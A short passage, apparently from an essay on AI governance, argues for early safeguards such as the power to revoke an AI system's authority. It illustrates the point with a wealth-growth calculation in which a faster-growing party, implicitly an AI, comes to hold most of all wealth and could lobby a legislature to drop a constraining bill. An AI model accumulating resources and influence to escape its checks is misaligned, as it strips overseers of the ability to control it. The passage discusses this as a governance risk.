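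The power to cancel an AI system's authority is a further safeguard, as long as people can bear the consequences of using it. All these measures have to be in place early, because rules agreed in advance do little if nobody can enforce them once one side is much stronger. Suppose two parties start with equal wealth and a legislature needs ten years to pass the levy. If one party's wealth grows at 6 per cent a year and the other's at 5, the faster party would by then hold 52 per cent of all wealth. If the faster party's wealth grew at 15 per cent instead, it would hold 71 per cent, and could spend some of it on persuading the legislature to drop the bill.
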